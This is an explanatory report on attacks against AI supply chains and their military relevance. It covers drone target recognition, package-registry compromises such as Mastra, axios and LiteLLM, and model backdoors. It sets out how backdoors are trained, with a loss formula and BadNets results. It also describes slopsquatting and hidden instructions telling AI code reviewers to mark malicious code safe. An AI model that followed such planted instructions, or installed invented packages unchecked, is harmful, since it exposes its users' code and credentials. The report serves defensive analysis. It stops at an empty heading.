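# Attacks on AI Supply Chains as a Threat to Weapons and National Security

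## What is an AI supply chain, and who depends on it?

An AI supply chain is everything used to build and run an AI system: data, models, software, chips, data centres and the services that host and update it. Few organisations make all of this themselves. A defence ministry that buys an AI product usually buys it from a company that used other people's images, started from someone else's model and relies on thousands of free software packages whose code its staff haven't read. In a supply chain attack, the attacker reaches the target by first compromising something the target gets from a supplier.

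Where an AI supply chain begins is partly a matter of choice. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, includes raw materials, and warns that too broad a definition scatters effort while too narrow a one misses risks. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from security agencies in eight countries, divides the chain into five parts: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. This shorter list is more useful for security because an intruder could tamper with every item on it.

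Armed forces already depend on AI supply chains. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, a small fraction of the nearly two million drones it built that year, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. By 2026 Ukrainian units were striking targets with more than 70 different systems that use AI or computer vision, and the government wanted the technology in every front-line drone, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. More than 1.6 million people have used GenAI.mil, the US Department of Defense's in-house AI platform, according to the department's digital and AI office, the CDAO.

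It is less clear how much power stations and waterworks depend on AI. They run on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. In December 2025, several governments published advice for operators who want to add AI to these systems. The advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, lists dangers such as models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety steps. Such advice is better evidence that there is interest in using AI this way than that its use is widespread.

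### From public images to a drone in the field

Suppose a small company makes a target-recognition module for drones. The module consists of a camera and a tiny computer that pick out vehicles on the ground and keep the drone on course when jamming cuts the operator's link. CSIS describes real Ukrainian firms that sell modules like this, about the size of a bar of soap.

The module maker starts with training data, the examples from which a model learns. It has little combat footage of its own, so it uses public images. Microsoft's COCO, a standard collection, holds 328,000 pictures with 2.5 million labels marking objects such as cars, people, apples and clocks. Another collection, VisDrone, contains footage that drones took over Chinese cities and suburbs. Companies, universities and hired annotators produce such collections. The module maker can open any picture and check its labels, but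 it cannot check millions of them, and it seldom knows who drew them. It can also compute a checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes. A matching checksum shows that the download is the same file the publisher posted, but, as NCSC New Zealand notes, it does not detect changes made before publication. Those changes can include data poisoning, which means planting material in training data to change what a model learns.

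Next the company downloads a pretrained model, which someone else has already trained on a large, general dataset. The download is mainly model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Hugging Face, the main public site for models, hosted more than 2.5 million of them in February 2026, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary published by RUSI, a London defence institute. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used the site's download records to study who supplies these models. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, individuals with no stated affiliation accounted for 34% of downloads, Chinese developers for 17% and American developers for 16%. The study also found a growing layer of intermediaries who compress or repackage other people's models, so a buyer who picks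 a famous model by name may be downloading a copy from someone they don't know.

The module maker can run the downloaded model and measure how often it is right, but it cannot tell from the weights how the model will behave in untested situations. Often it also cannot find out what data the model was trained on. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Their figures cover all users, including hobbyists, so they don't show what armies choose. The best evidence on armies again comes from Ukraine, where Breaking Defense (2025) reported that most of the algorithms in self-guiding drones derive from free open-source models that engineers retrain on classified battle footage.

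That retraining is necessary. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), a project of European defence firms and research institutes, tested free models on 3,316 frames from a military collection that no public model could have been trained on. The best scored about 29 out of 100 on average precision, a measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. Extra training on VisDrone raised the best score for aerial views from 18.7 to 27.1, but on a stricter version of the measure no model passed 10 for small objects seen from above. The study concluded that training on military images is still crucial. A serious module maker will therefore add its own training data, but it will still be building on a model made by outsiders.

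To train and run the model, the company also needs software it did not write. A dependency is a piece of software that another program needs and usually downloads automatically, often from a package registry, a public store such as npm. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) measured 48 open-source projects that together could make up a complete AI system. The projects directly name 4,664 packages. Including the packages that those packages need in turn, the total is 11,508, with some 392 million lines of code. Each line an operator chooses brings in nearly four more that the operator did not choose. A soap-sized module contains only a small part of this code, but the workshop that trains it uses much more. Most of the code is open for anyone to read, but there is so much that it is hard to review. If the company's programmers work with AI agents,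 models that plan steps and operate other programs, each tool they connect adds another supplier.

The finished model goes onto a chip. The drone maker Quantum Systems uses Nvidia's small Jetson computers in the reconnaissance drones it supplies to Ukraine. A handful of companies, above all Taiwan's TSMC, make the advanced chips that AI depends on. Less attention goes to chips that customers can rewire after manufacture, which are common in defence systems. Brackett points out that these come from older production lines, where China has built up huge state-backed capacity. A buyer can test what a chip does and insist on signed firmware, the low-level software that comes with it, but can hardly trace the circuits of a finished processor.

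To fit the model onto such a small computer, engineers store its weights less precisely, for example as 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit fractions. Smith and Ingram (2025) count this conversion as a separate opening for attackers in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia. Even without an attacker, the model that flies differs slightly from the full-precision model the company tested.

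The model then needs updates, because enemy vehicles and camouflage change. The company retrains it on new footage, perhaps on rented cloud machines, and sends the new weights to the front. The team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones and missiles, needs about a week to gather recordings of a new weapon and then upgrades every station's software remotely, CSIS reports. The Pentagon wants similar speed from its commercial vendors. In a strategy memo, it asks for their latest models within 30 days of public release, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. A careful unit can check an update's signature and try it on a few drones first. A customer who can use a model only through the provider's servers has fewer safeguards, because the provider can replace the model without changing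 its name and the customer has no copy of the old one to go back to.

### Three kinds of harm

An attacker somewhere along this chain can steal secrets, alter behaviour or stop the service. A malicious package on the module maker's computers could steal the battle footage, which shows where the drones fly and what they look for. Tampering with the model could make it worse at everything or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a particular marking on a tank. A sabotaged update could disable every module at once. Smith and Ingram argue that AI makes attackers more interested in altering behaviour. Instead of seeking access and files, as intruders once did, they may want to slow an AI system down, flood it with false alarms or gradually reduce its accuracy.

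Service can also stop without tampering. In 2025, a dispute over the Dutch chip company Nexperia led to export controls on its chips from China, which caused problems for carmakers. This is coercion rather than a supply chain attack, so remedies include a stockpile or a second supplier, but not code review.

To attack a drone directly, someone can jam its radio, set out inflatable tanks as decoys or paint a pattern that confuses its recognition software. They have to do this near the front, against equipment whose owner expects an attack, and repeat it for each drone. An attack through a supplier can take place away from the front, where it is less expected, and a single attack can affect many systems. RUSI gives the example of Shai-Hulud, a 2025 attack that entered a handful of popular npm packages and spread through routine updates to as many as 25,000 projects.

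An attacker who poisons a public image collection cannot know which weapons makers will use it, or whether those companies' retraining will remove the change. Breaking into the module maker's update server solves both problems, but it reaches only that company's customers, and the attacker is again attacking a firm that has reason to be on its guard.

### Why learned components resist inspection

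A programmer who wanted the module to ignore tanks with a white stripe would have to write that rule in the code, where a reviewer could find it. In a trained model, the same rule would be spread across millions of weights, and reading them would not be enough to reveal what the model will do. Cesarano and Monperrus base their analysis on this difference between components whose behaviour is written as explicit logic and components that acquire it in training.

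Software engineers can also check a program by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the result, bit for bit, with the copy the supplier shipped. Any difference exposes tampering. This check doesn't work for model training, because graphics processors schedule their work in a slightly different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. Over millions of steps, two untampered runs on the same machines end with different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. A valid signature doesn't settle the matter either, because an intruder who controls the training machines can produce a poisoned model that is then properly signed. NCSC New Zealand nonetheless recommends rebuilding as a safeguard for models. The advice is sound for steps that give the same output every time, such as converting a file's format, but Cesarano and Monperrus have the stronger argument about the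 training step itself.

Failures in learned components are also harder to notice than failures in ordinary code, which tends to crash or print an error when it breaks. A damaged model keeps returning plausible answers. If it misses a few more tanks than it did last month, it is hard to tell whether the cause is damage or fog.

AI supply chains are harder to trace because developers build models from other models. They fine-tune one model into another, train small models to imitate large ones, and merge several into one, so a single model may have many parents. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) draws on about 3 million recorded parent-child links among 1.86 million entries on Hugging Face, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 descendants of one IBM language model. Both papers cover only the links that somebody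 recorded. Most components lack provenance, a verifiable record of where they came from and who changed them. In 2023, researchers at Stanford identified about a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned pictures, and recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. Nobody could list all the models derived from it, because no software linked them to the collection.

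### The argument for a national security threat

RUSI's commentary calls supply chain compromise a "plausible route" to espionage and disruption once AI is part of defence and critical infrastructure. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Adversaries, meaning hostile states and groups working for them, attack suppliers.
2. They can reach the components of AI systems, and not only ordinary software.
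3. Those components sit in systems that matter, such as weapons and power grids.
4. Tampering would escape notice for long enough to take effect.
5. The effect would be worth the effort, compared with the other means an adversary has.

Records of real intrusions can settle the first of these claims. Experiments can provide evidence on the second and fourth, although poisoning a model in a laboratory does not show that a spy could gain access to someone else's model. Ukraine's drones support the third fairly well for weapons, but the claim is weaker for the power grid. The fifth has to be inferred from what states want and what other options they have.

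How strongly the argument depends on each premise also varies with the harm. A thief needs the tampering to stay hidden only until the files are out, and a saboteur who grounds a drone fleet on the day of an offensive may not mind being discovered the day after. Altering a model's behaviour is the most demanding, because the change has to survive retraining, conversion to run on a smaller chip, testing and months of use, and then make a difference when it appears. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, a human operator still makes the final decision on each target. This limits what a corrupted recogniser could do before lock-on, but not afterwards, when the drone may fly without a link. An adversary considering such an attack also has the option of jamming, which already works.

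## Do hostile states attack the software that AI is built on?

They do. In the clearest case, in June 2026, hackers working for North Korea inserted malicious code into more than 140 packages of Mastra, a free framework that programmers use to build AI agents. The hackers were mainly after cryptocurrency. Other states have broken into defence firms to steal secrets. None of these intrusions is known to have changed how a weapon behaves, so there is much stronger evidence that adversaries attack suppliers than that they reach weapons by doing so.

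### Two precedents

In 2019 intruders got into the systems on which SolarWinds, a Texas software company, assembled its updates. In February 2020 they added a backdoor to Orion, the company's program for monitoring the networks of large organisations. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The intruders went on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, by the White House's count. One was the Department of Energy, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, though it said that the malicious code had reached only its business networks. In April 2021 the US government blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and said that its intelligence agencies had high confidence in this judgement. It published technical details of the intrusion but not the intelligence that pointed to the SVR, and Russia denied involvement.

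Nobody has publicly identified the attacker in the XZ Utils case. XZ Utils is a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and for years one unpaid volunteer maintained it. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements for about two years and gained the right to publish releases. In early 2024 this person hid code in the tool that would have let the holder of a secret key take over affected machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the code that March after noticing that remote logins took about half a second too long. Most versions of Linux had not yet adopted the altered release.

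*Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, a report from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, cites XZ Utils as an example of how a patient attacker can exploit a volunteer's trust and limited time, but it does not identify the attacker. Many people reasonably suspect a state, because few criminals would work for two years before earning anything, but the attacker's patience is weak evidence of who they worked for.

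### From a rehearsal to axios

The North Korean campaign went through npm, the registry for JavaScript, which is the language of websites and many AI tools. In March 2025 the hackers put an altered file, named after the legitimate package core-js, into an obscure package called typo-crypto. The file did nothing until another program passed it a value beginning with 0098273. Then it downloaded a second program made for the machine's operating system, whether Windows, macOS or Linux. The trigger worked like one in a backdoored AI model, except that an analyst who unscrambled the code could read it. Few people downloaded the package, and AWS thinks the group was rehearsing.

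The rehearsal went unnoticed for about a year. AWS's analysts found it only when they traced an internet domain connected with the axios attack of March 2026, and then reported the file to a public database of malicious packages. The group's attacks on popular packages were discovered within hours. An attacker who infects few machines seems able to stay hidden far longer than one who infects many, which would suit an adversary with a single target.

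In September 2025 the same group compromised debug and chalk, two small utilities used by a huge number of JavaScript programs. According to AWS, the hackers deceived a trusted maintainer, gained access to the packages and published updates containing malicious code. Organisations whose systems automatically fetch the latest version received the malicious code. The attack reached roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours, according to figures from the security company Wiz that AWS cites.

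The next target was axios, which programs use to send and fetch data over the web. Its current version line has more than 100 million downloads a week, and an older line has 83 million. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), Google's account of the attack, places it between 00:21 and 03:20 UTC on 31 March 2026. The hackers had taken over a maintainer's account and changed its email address to one of their own. They left the axios code unchanged but added a dependency, plain-crypto-js, which npm then installed along with it. A script in that dependency put a remote-control program on the machine, then deleted itself and tried to restore the original package file to hide the attack.

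If downloads were spread evenly through the week, the main version line of axios would have been downloaded about 1.8 million times in three hours. That figure doesn't measure the number of victims, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, and projects that had fixed their version number would not have taken the new release. Other popular packages depend on axios, so some people who received the malicious version had probably never heard of the package.

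### How the Mastra attack worked

The Mastra attack is the incident in this series that directly involves AI software. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack* describes Mastra as a framework for building AI agents and workflows, with ready-made connections to the major model providers. A company that wants an agent to search its documents or operate its other programs can build it on Mastra and save months of work. The affected packages have about 8 million combined weekly downloads.

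The hackers took over an account called "ehindero" so they could publish Mastra packages. According to Microsoft (2026), whose investigators reconstructed the attack, the account belonged to a listed maintainer with publishing rights across the whole project.

To carry the malicious code, they published easy-day-js, an imitation of dayjs, a date library with 57 million weekly downloads. They copied the author's name and source code address from dayjs. The first version, 1.11.21, published at 07:05 UTC on 16 June, contained only the genuine dayjs code, so anyone who inspected it would have found nothing malicious. At 01:01 on 17 June they published version 1.11.22, which added only an install script.

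At 01:20 the attackers began on Mastra itself, and within 45 minutes they had published new versions of 141 packages. Their only change to the main package was to add easy-day-js as a dependency, with the version set to 1.11.21 or any later compatible one. A reviewer who looked up 1.11.21 would have seen the clean copy, while npm fetched the newer one.

npm could run a script as soon as it had installed a package, a feature that developers use for routine setup. The hackers' script was about 4.5 kilobytes of scrambled code. It switched off the check that a server is what it claims to be, downloaded a second program from the hackers' server and started it as a hidden process. A programmer did not have to use Mastra, or even open it, because installing it was enough. That applied equally to the automated systems that companies use to build and test their software. (From version 12, npm no longer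 runs such scripts unless the user allows them.)

The second program set itself to run at every login, under names that resembled ordinary programming tools. It checked the browser's extensions against a list of 166 cryptocurrency wallets, copied the browsing history, listed the installed applications and running processes, and then waited for commands. Microsoft advised anyone affected to replace every password, access token and key on the machine. These credentials may be more useful than a wallet in an attack on suppliers, because an attacker can use a developer's publishing token to compromise another package.

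The initial attack ran automatically against everyone who installed the package, but the hackers then chose a few victims to attack manually. On those machines, Microsoft saw the hackers install another remote-control program, set the antivirus software to ignore a Windows system folder, and create a service that started with the computer and had full control of it.

Microsoft noticed the attack because of an unusual release of the main Mastra package. An automated pipeline had published every earlier version, but someone published this one by hand from an anonymous email address, with no corresponding change in the project's public source code.

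### How sure are the investigators?

Each company that investigated has its own name for the hackers. Microsoft calls them Sapphire Sleet and blames them for Mastra with high confidence. AWS blames the same group for typo-crypto, debug, chalk and axios, with medium confidence. Larsen and colleagues attribute axios to a group they call UNC1069 and do not state a confidence level. Microsoft says that UNC1069 and Sapphire Sleet overlap. The two names may not cover exactly the same hackers, because each company defines a group by the intrusions it has seen.

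The evidence consists of resemblances to earlier attacks. Google's analysts found that the remote-control program in the axios attack was developed from one UNC1069 had used before. Both programs fetched commands in the same way and used the same temporary folders. Its server was also linked to a VPN address the group had used. AWS relied on reused code, similar install scripts and traces of the servers that controlled the malware.

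Comparing the Google and Microsoft reports reveals more similarities between the axios and Mastra attacks. In both, a program on Windows machines identified itself to its server as Internet Explorer 8, a browser from 2009, and used a hidden file called system.bat to restart under the label "MicrosoftUpdate". An impostor could have copied these details, because Google published them eleven weeks before the Mastra attack. Servers are harder to copy, and Microsoft says the hackers had used the same ones in earlier operations.

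All this makes it likely that one group was behind the whole series. Investigators linked that group to the North Korean state earlier, and each new report relies on that link. If the early attributions were wrong, the three companies could agree with one another and still repeat the mistake. No published evidence suggests that they were wrong, but "high confidence" here means a strong match with a known group, and outsiders cannot fully check how investigators first tied the group to Pyongyang.

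### Money, and what else the access could be used for

Microsoft and AWS agree that the motive is money. Microsoft writes that Sapphire Sleet mostly attacks the financial sector and steals cryptocurrency to raise revenue, and that any technology it takes usually concerns cryptocurrency trading. AWS points out that popular packages are an efficient target for a group that wants money, since compromising a few of them gives access to thousands of organisations at once. Neither company describes an attempt to take model weights, alter a model or sabotage a weapon. Mastra may have attracted the hackers simply because its users are software developers, who are more likely than most people to have cryptocurrency wallets and valuable keys on their computers.

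United Nations investigators have reported for years that North Korea spends stolen cryptocurrency on its nuclear and missile programmes. The campaign may therefore have already helped to arm an adversary without tampering with another country's weapons.

The same access would be useful to a spy. The program from the axios attack could list a machine's folders and run whatever its operators sent. The program from the Mastra attack sent its operators a description of each machine before they decided what to do with it. Thieves use those descriptions to find wallets, but a spy could use them to find a company like the drone-module maker in the previous section, whose workshop computers hold battle footage and perhaps the keys for signing updates.

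Attackers already have ways to single out a victim. AWS has seen packages that check the computer's name, the user's name and whether the machine belongs to a company network before doing anything else. Attackers add these checks to avoid detection on analysts' test machines, but they could also use them to confine an attack to one company.

AWS also describes packages that are harmless as published but contact an outside server each time they start. The attacker can make every installed copy malicious by changing the server's response, without publishing a new release that anyone could inspect. A drone that flies without a communications link could not receive such a change, but the computers used to build its software could.

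But spies have good reason to avoid packages as popular as axios, because an attack on one alerts security companies around the world within hours, and spies usually want to keep their access for months. The SolarWinds intruders kept theirs for most of 2020 by leaving the great majority of infected customers alone. North Korea also has other hackers for military targets. Google's researchers have seen one group, APT45, attack South Korean defence and semiconductor companies, and another, UNC2970, send fake job offers to people in aerospace and defence. Sapphire Sleet could pass access to such groups, but neither Microsoft nor AWS reports that it has.

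Sabotage would be more demanding than espionage. The saboteur would also have to wait for an army to start using the altered product, whereas stealing a wallet brings in money immediately.

### Theft from defence firms

States break into companies that make weapons. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base* describes Russian attempts to compromise contractors whose products are used in Ukraine, with a focus on drones. China's groups have persistently targeted the defence sector too, and China runs more hacking campaigns than any other country, according to Google's *How we’re helping democracies stay ahead of digital threats*.

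Most of the known cases are theft or preparation for it. The Hacker News (2026) reports Google's findings on Iranian hackers who pose as recruiters to reach aerospace workers, and on a Chinese group that sends tailored emails to current and former employees of large contractors. Another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, better known for infiltrating American utilities, has probed the login pages of North American defence contractors. Chinese groups often enter through devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls. These attacks target a contractor's own equipment and don't alter its products.

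A few cases look more like supply chain attacks. A group that Google calls UNC5125, which targets Ukraine's front-line drone units, built a website that imitated a Ukrainian military AI company and used it to spread password-stealing software for Android phones. Suspected Russian spies disguised another phone program as an update for Kropyva, a combat control system that Ukrainian troops use. In both cases the hackers used a supplier's name but did not break into its systems, so a soldier who went to the real source would have received the real product. Still, these cases show that adversaries know which military software soldiers trust and see a fake update as a good way to reach them.

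The closest case to supply-chain tampering in Google's findings was at a research institution in the United States. In late 2023 a Chinese-linked group, UNC6508, broke into the institution's copy of REDCap, a program for managing research data. Its malware intercepted the program's upgrade process, kept access to the machine and stole passwords. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026), the group spent more than a year taking data from research facilities in the United States and Canada, and looked for material on defence intelligence and military strategy in the Indo-Pacific. The group altered the software on the victim's machine, after the supplier had delivered it, so the change did not affect other REDCap users.

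Help Net Security's *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption*, an interview with the Google analyst Luke McNamara, describes a shift from espionage towards disrupting production. Google's summary partly supports this, but it is about hackers and extortionists who threaten manufacturers, and therefore the supply of parts in a crisis. An extortionist who stops a factory can delay weapons, but those the factory does produce still work as designed.

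By November 2026 attackers were also using AI to break in. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that Google saw attackers use two freely available AI hacking tools, CAIRN and PentAGI, against a US aerospace organisation and targets across Asia. The security company Palo Alto Networks described a suspected Chinese group that combined CAIRN with two Chinese open models. Jones (2026), in *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries*, reports that the group attacked at least 19 organisations, including American defence and chip companies, and got into or took data from 10 of them. The attackers in these cases used AI as a tool rather than targeting it, but the cases are relevant because AI reduces the effort needed to steal from suppliers, including small ones that were once hardly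 worth a skilled hacker's time.

Theft from a contractor can also help hackers tamper with its products. Source code shows which packages the contractor depends on, and a stolen signing key would make a false update look genuine. Google reports many thefts from contractors, but no case in which hackers then changed a weapon maker's product before delivery.

### Criminals and AI software

Criminals have attacked AI software at least as directly as states have. LiteLLM is a free program that lets software use models from many companies through a single connection. On 24 March 2026, a week before the axios attack, two malicious versions of it appeared on PyPI, the package registry for the Python programming language. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they appeared at 10:39 UTC and were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. According to a later update, the developers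 and PyPI had deleted both by 16:00, and a check of the previous 20 versions found no sign of tampering (LiteLLM, 2026).

LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their software for weaknesses. Such a scanner runs inside the system that builds the product, where the publishing keys are, so anyone who controls the scanner may be able to reach the keys. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were not affected, because it fixes the exact version of every dependency.

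A criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for this attack and for related ones on Trivy and the security company Checkmarx. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the group planted a program that stole cloud keys and GitHub access tokens from the machines developers use to build software, and made money from the stolen credentials by working with ransomware and extortion gangs. Larsen and colleagues warned that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets might be circulating after this and other recent attacks.

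Judged by what they took, these criminals came closer to AI systems than the North Koreans did. The North Korean hackers who got into Mastra, a framework for AI agents, searched for cryptocurrency wallets, while the LiteLLM attack could expose the keys that companies use to reach their AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that an intruder with access to an organisation's AI systems could use its internal models to find and collect sensitive information, but the group does not describe a case of this happening.

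Criminals have also targeted OpenClaw, an AI agent that users extend with downloadable "skills". In February 2026 VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, reported malicious packages disguised as skills. Users give OpenClaw wide access to their computers, so a malicious skill can read files, run commands and download more malware. VirusTotal now scans everything that people upload to OpenClaw's public store.

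State hackers and criminals use much the same methods. They take over a trusted account or build system, quickly publish a malicious update, and collect whatever the infected machines hold. Investigators can therefore learn little from the method about who is behind an attack. Criminals may also supply states. TeamPCP passed its stolen keys to extortion gangs, and it could presumably sell a defence contractor's keys to an intelligence service, though Google does not report such a sale.

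Google's researchers also observed that, in early 2026, attackers had not found a way past the core security of the leading models. They instead attacked the libraries, connectors and skills that make up the software around the models. This only partly supports the premise that adversaries can reach the components of AI systems. They can reach the software, and in publicly known cases they have used it to steal.

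### Packages that an AI assistant invents

AI coding assistants have created a new opening for attackers because they sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. They produce names that sound right without looking them up. Anyone can register an unused name on a public registry, so an attacker can ask an assistant for help with many programming tasks, note the packages it invents, and publish malicious code under those names. The next programmer who gets the same recommendation will find that the package exists and install it.

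Security researchers call this slopsquatting. It resembles the older trick of registering misspelled names of popular packages, but the victim has not mistyped anything or visited a suspicious site. A careful programmer who searches for the package will find a page for it, with documentation that the attacker may well have written with AI. AWS describes the technique as emerging and gives no example of a victim, so it is a plausible danger but not yet something states are known to have done.

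An attacker who uses this technique cannot choose who will be affected. The attacker might be able to target a specialised group, such as people who write software for controlling drones, by asking the assistant about their work and registering the package names it invents. Nobody has publicly documented an adversary doing this. It would work only if the assistant gave the same wrong name to different people, and an assistant that checks the registry before answering would soon detect that a package was a day old.

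Agents that install software unsupervised add to the exposure. When an assistant only gives advice, a person reads the package name and has a chance to notice warning signs, such as a package for a common task having only 12 downloads. An agent can invent a name and install the package registered under it in about a second. If install scripts are allowed, the malicious code runs immediately, as it did with Mastra, and it has the same access as the agent, which may include the company's source code and cloud accounts. A company with many agents also makes many more of these choices than its programmers used to, and people review fewer of them.

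Adding a second AI as a reviewer is only a partial safeguard. AWS expects attackers to hide instructions to AI reviewers in the comments and documentation of malicious packages, for example to skip a certain file or mark the code as safe. An AI reviewer may follow such an instruction, even though a human reader would probably find it strange.

### The incidents compared

Armed forces seldom publish what intruders have done to them, so "none known" in this table is a weaker statement than "none".

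| Incident | Actor | AI component involved | Known military effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Russia's SVR (US government, high confidence) | None | Spying on US agencies; no known effect on weapons |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Unknown | None | None known |
| typo-crypto, debug and chalk, 2025 | North Korean group (AWS, medium confidence) | None specifically; general JavaScript packages | None known |
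| axios, March 2026 | The same group (AWS, medium confidence; Google gives no level) | None specifically; a general JavaScript package | None known |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | TeamPCP, criminals | Software that connects programs to AI models | None known |
| Mastra, June 2026 | North Korean group (Microsoft, high confidence) | Framework for building AI agents | None known |
| Intrusions at defence firms and military users, 2023–2026 | Groups linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran | Mostly none; one group imitated a Ukrainian military AI company | Theft of data; no known change to a weapon |

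## How can a model be tampered with before it is delivered?

An attacker can plant bad examples in the training data, change the weights after training, or hide malicious code in the model file. Researchers have demonstrated all three. Outside the laboratory, investigators have found many malicious files, but nobody has publicly confirmed that an adversary planted a hidden trigger in a model people relied on.

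Poisoning data requires the least access. The attacker only has to get material into a dataset that a developer will later use, and the developer's own training then produces the flaw.

To alter weights, an attacker needs a copy of a finished model and a way to pass off the changed version as the original. Anyone can download an open model, train it a little further on bad examples and upload it again. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) mentions PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers offered a tampered model under a name that users could mistake for the real one. The attacker doesn't need the original training data, because some methods generate substitute examples from the model itself. The attacker can also make the bad behavior appear only after the model is compressed. Smith and Ingram cite experiments in which the rounding errors from compression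 trigger it. A company that tested only the full-precision version would see nothing wrong, but the compressed version on a drone's chip would misbehave.

A model file can carry malicious code without affecting the model's behaviour. Many developers save models in pickle, a Python format that can store instructions as well as numbers. When a programmer loads the file, Python runs the instructions with whatever access the programmer has. Researchers found more than 100 malicious files of this kind on Hugging Face in early 2024, according to Smith and Ingram, and were still finding them a year later, after new safeguards had appeared. The software library Keras had a similar weakness in a feature that lets developers add their own operations to a model. Its makers added a safe mode, but the library still accepted older files without that protection. These attacks are ordinary malware stored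 in a model file, and a scanner can look for them because the file contains readable instructions.

### How a backdoor passes its tests

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones. Let f be the model, x an ordinary input and y its correct label. Let T(x) be the same input with the trigger added, and t the answer the attacker wants. To build a backdoor, the attacker looks for weights that make this sum small, averaged over many examples:

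loss(f(x), y) + λ · loss(f(T(x)), t)

The part before the plus sign keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs. The part after it trains the model to answer t whenever the trigger is present, and λ sets the weight of this second part. An attacker who runs the training can use this sum directly, while one who can only poison data gets much the same result by adding triggered pictures labeled t to the training data. The developer then unknowingly trains the model to fit those pictures along with the rest, and adding more of them has a similar effect to raising λ.

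Researchers judge a backdoor by clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free inputs that the model handles correctly, and attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the attacker's answer. An effective backdoor scores high on both. Some studies also test inputs that contain something similar to the trigger, because a backdoor that responds to those is more likely to be discovered.

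Suppose the drone-module maker buys a recogniser and tests it on 10,000 ordinary images. It gets 9,700 right, a clean accuracy of 97%, which is what the contract requires. The model also has a backdoor that makes it classify a tank as a truck if the tank has a white stripe. Given 200 pictures of striped tanks, it would label 190 as trucks, an attack success rate of 95%. The buyer's test doesn't reveal this because none of the 10,000 images shows a striped tank, and a test with a million ordinary images would be no better. Even if the test had included ten pictures of striped tanks, they would have added only about nine errors to the expected 300, which is less than the number of errors would vary from one random set of images to the next.

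### The first backdoors

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoors in image classifiers. In its scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a model and accepts it if it reaches an agreed accuracy on images the trainer has never seen. A dishonest trainer must reach that accuracy while making the model fail on images that contain a trigger.

BadNets first tested the attack on handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, and tried all 90 ways of making a model misread one digit as another. Errors on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of digits with the trigger.

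They then tested the attack on American traffic signs, using a trigger the size of a sticky note. When the trigger was a yellow square, the model misclassified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an untampered model. A small picture of a bomb worked on 94.2% of stop signs but lowered ordinary accuracy by nearly three points. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows the trigger can work outside a dataset, though one photograph is little evidence of how well it works in rain, at different distances or with a moving camera.

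Their last experiment is closest to what the module maker does. They took a backdoored model trained on American signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The new model classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. For a model retrained from a clean original, accuracy fell much less, from 72.7% to 70.2%. Amplifying the parts of the backdoored network that responded to the trigger lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3%, which a careful buyer might notice.

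So the backdoor continued to make mistakes more likely after retraining, but the experiment did not show that an attacker could still choose the mistake. The researchers also retrained only the later layers, as was common practice. Retraining the whole network would disturb a backdoor more.

*BadNets* also assumed that the attacker ran the training and could poison as much data as necessary. Gu and colleagues thought it notable that the digit attack worked with "only" 10% of the training images poisoned, but no outsider could realistically supply a tenth of a dataset with hundreds of millions of images.

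### Getting poison into public data

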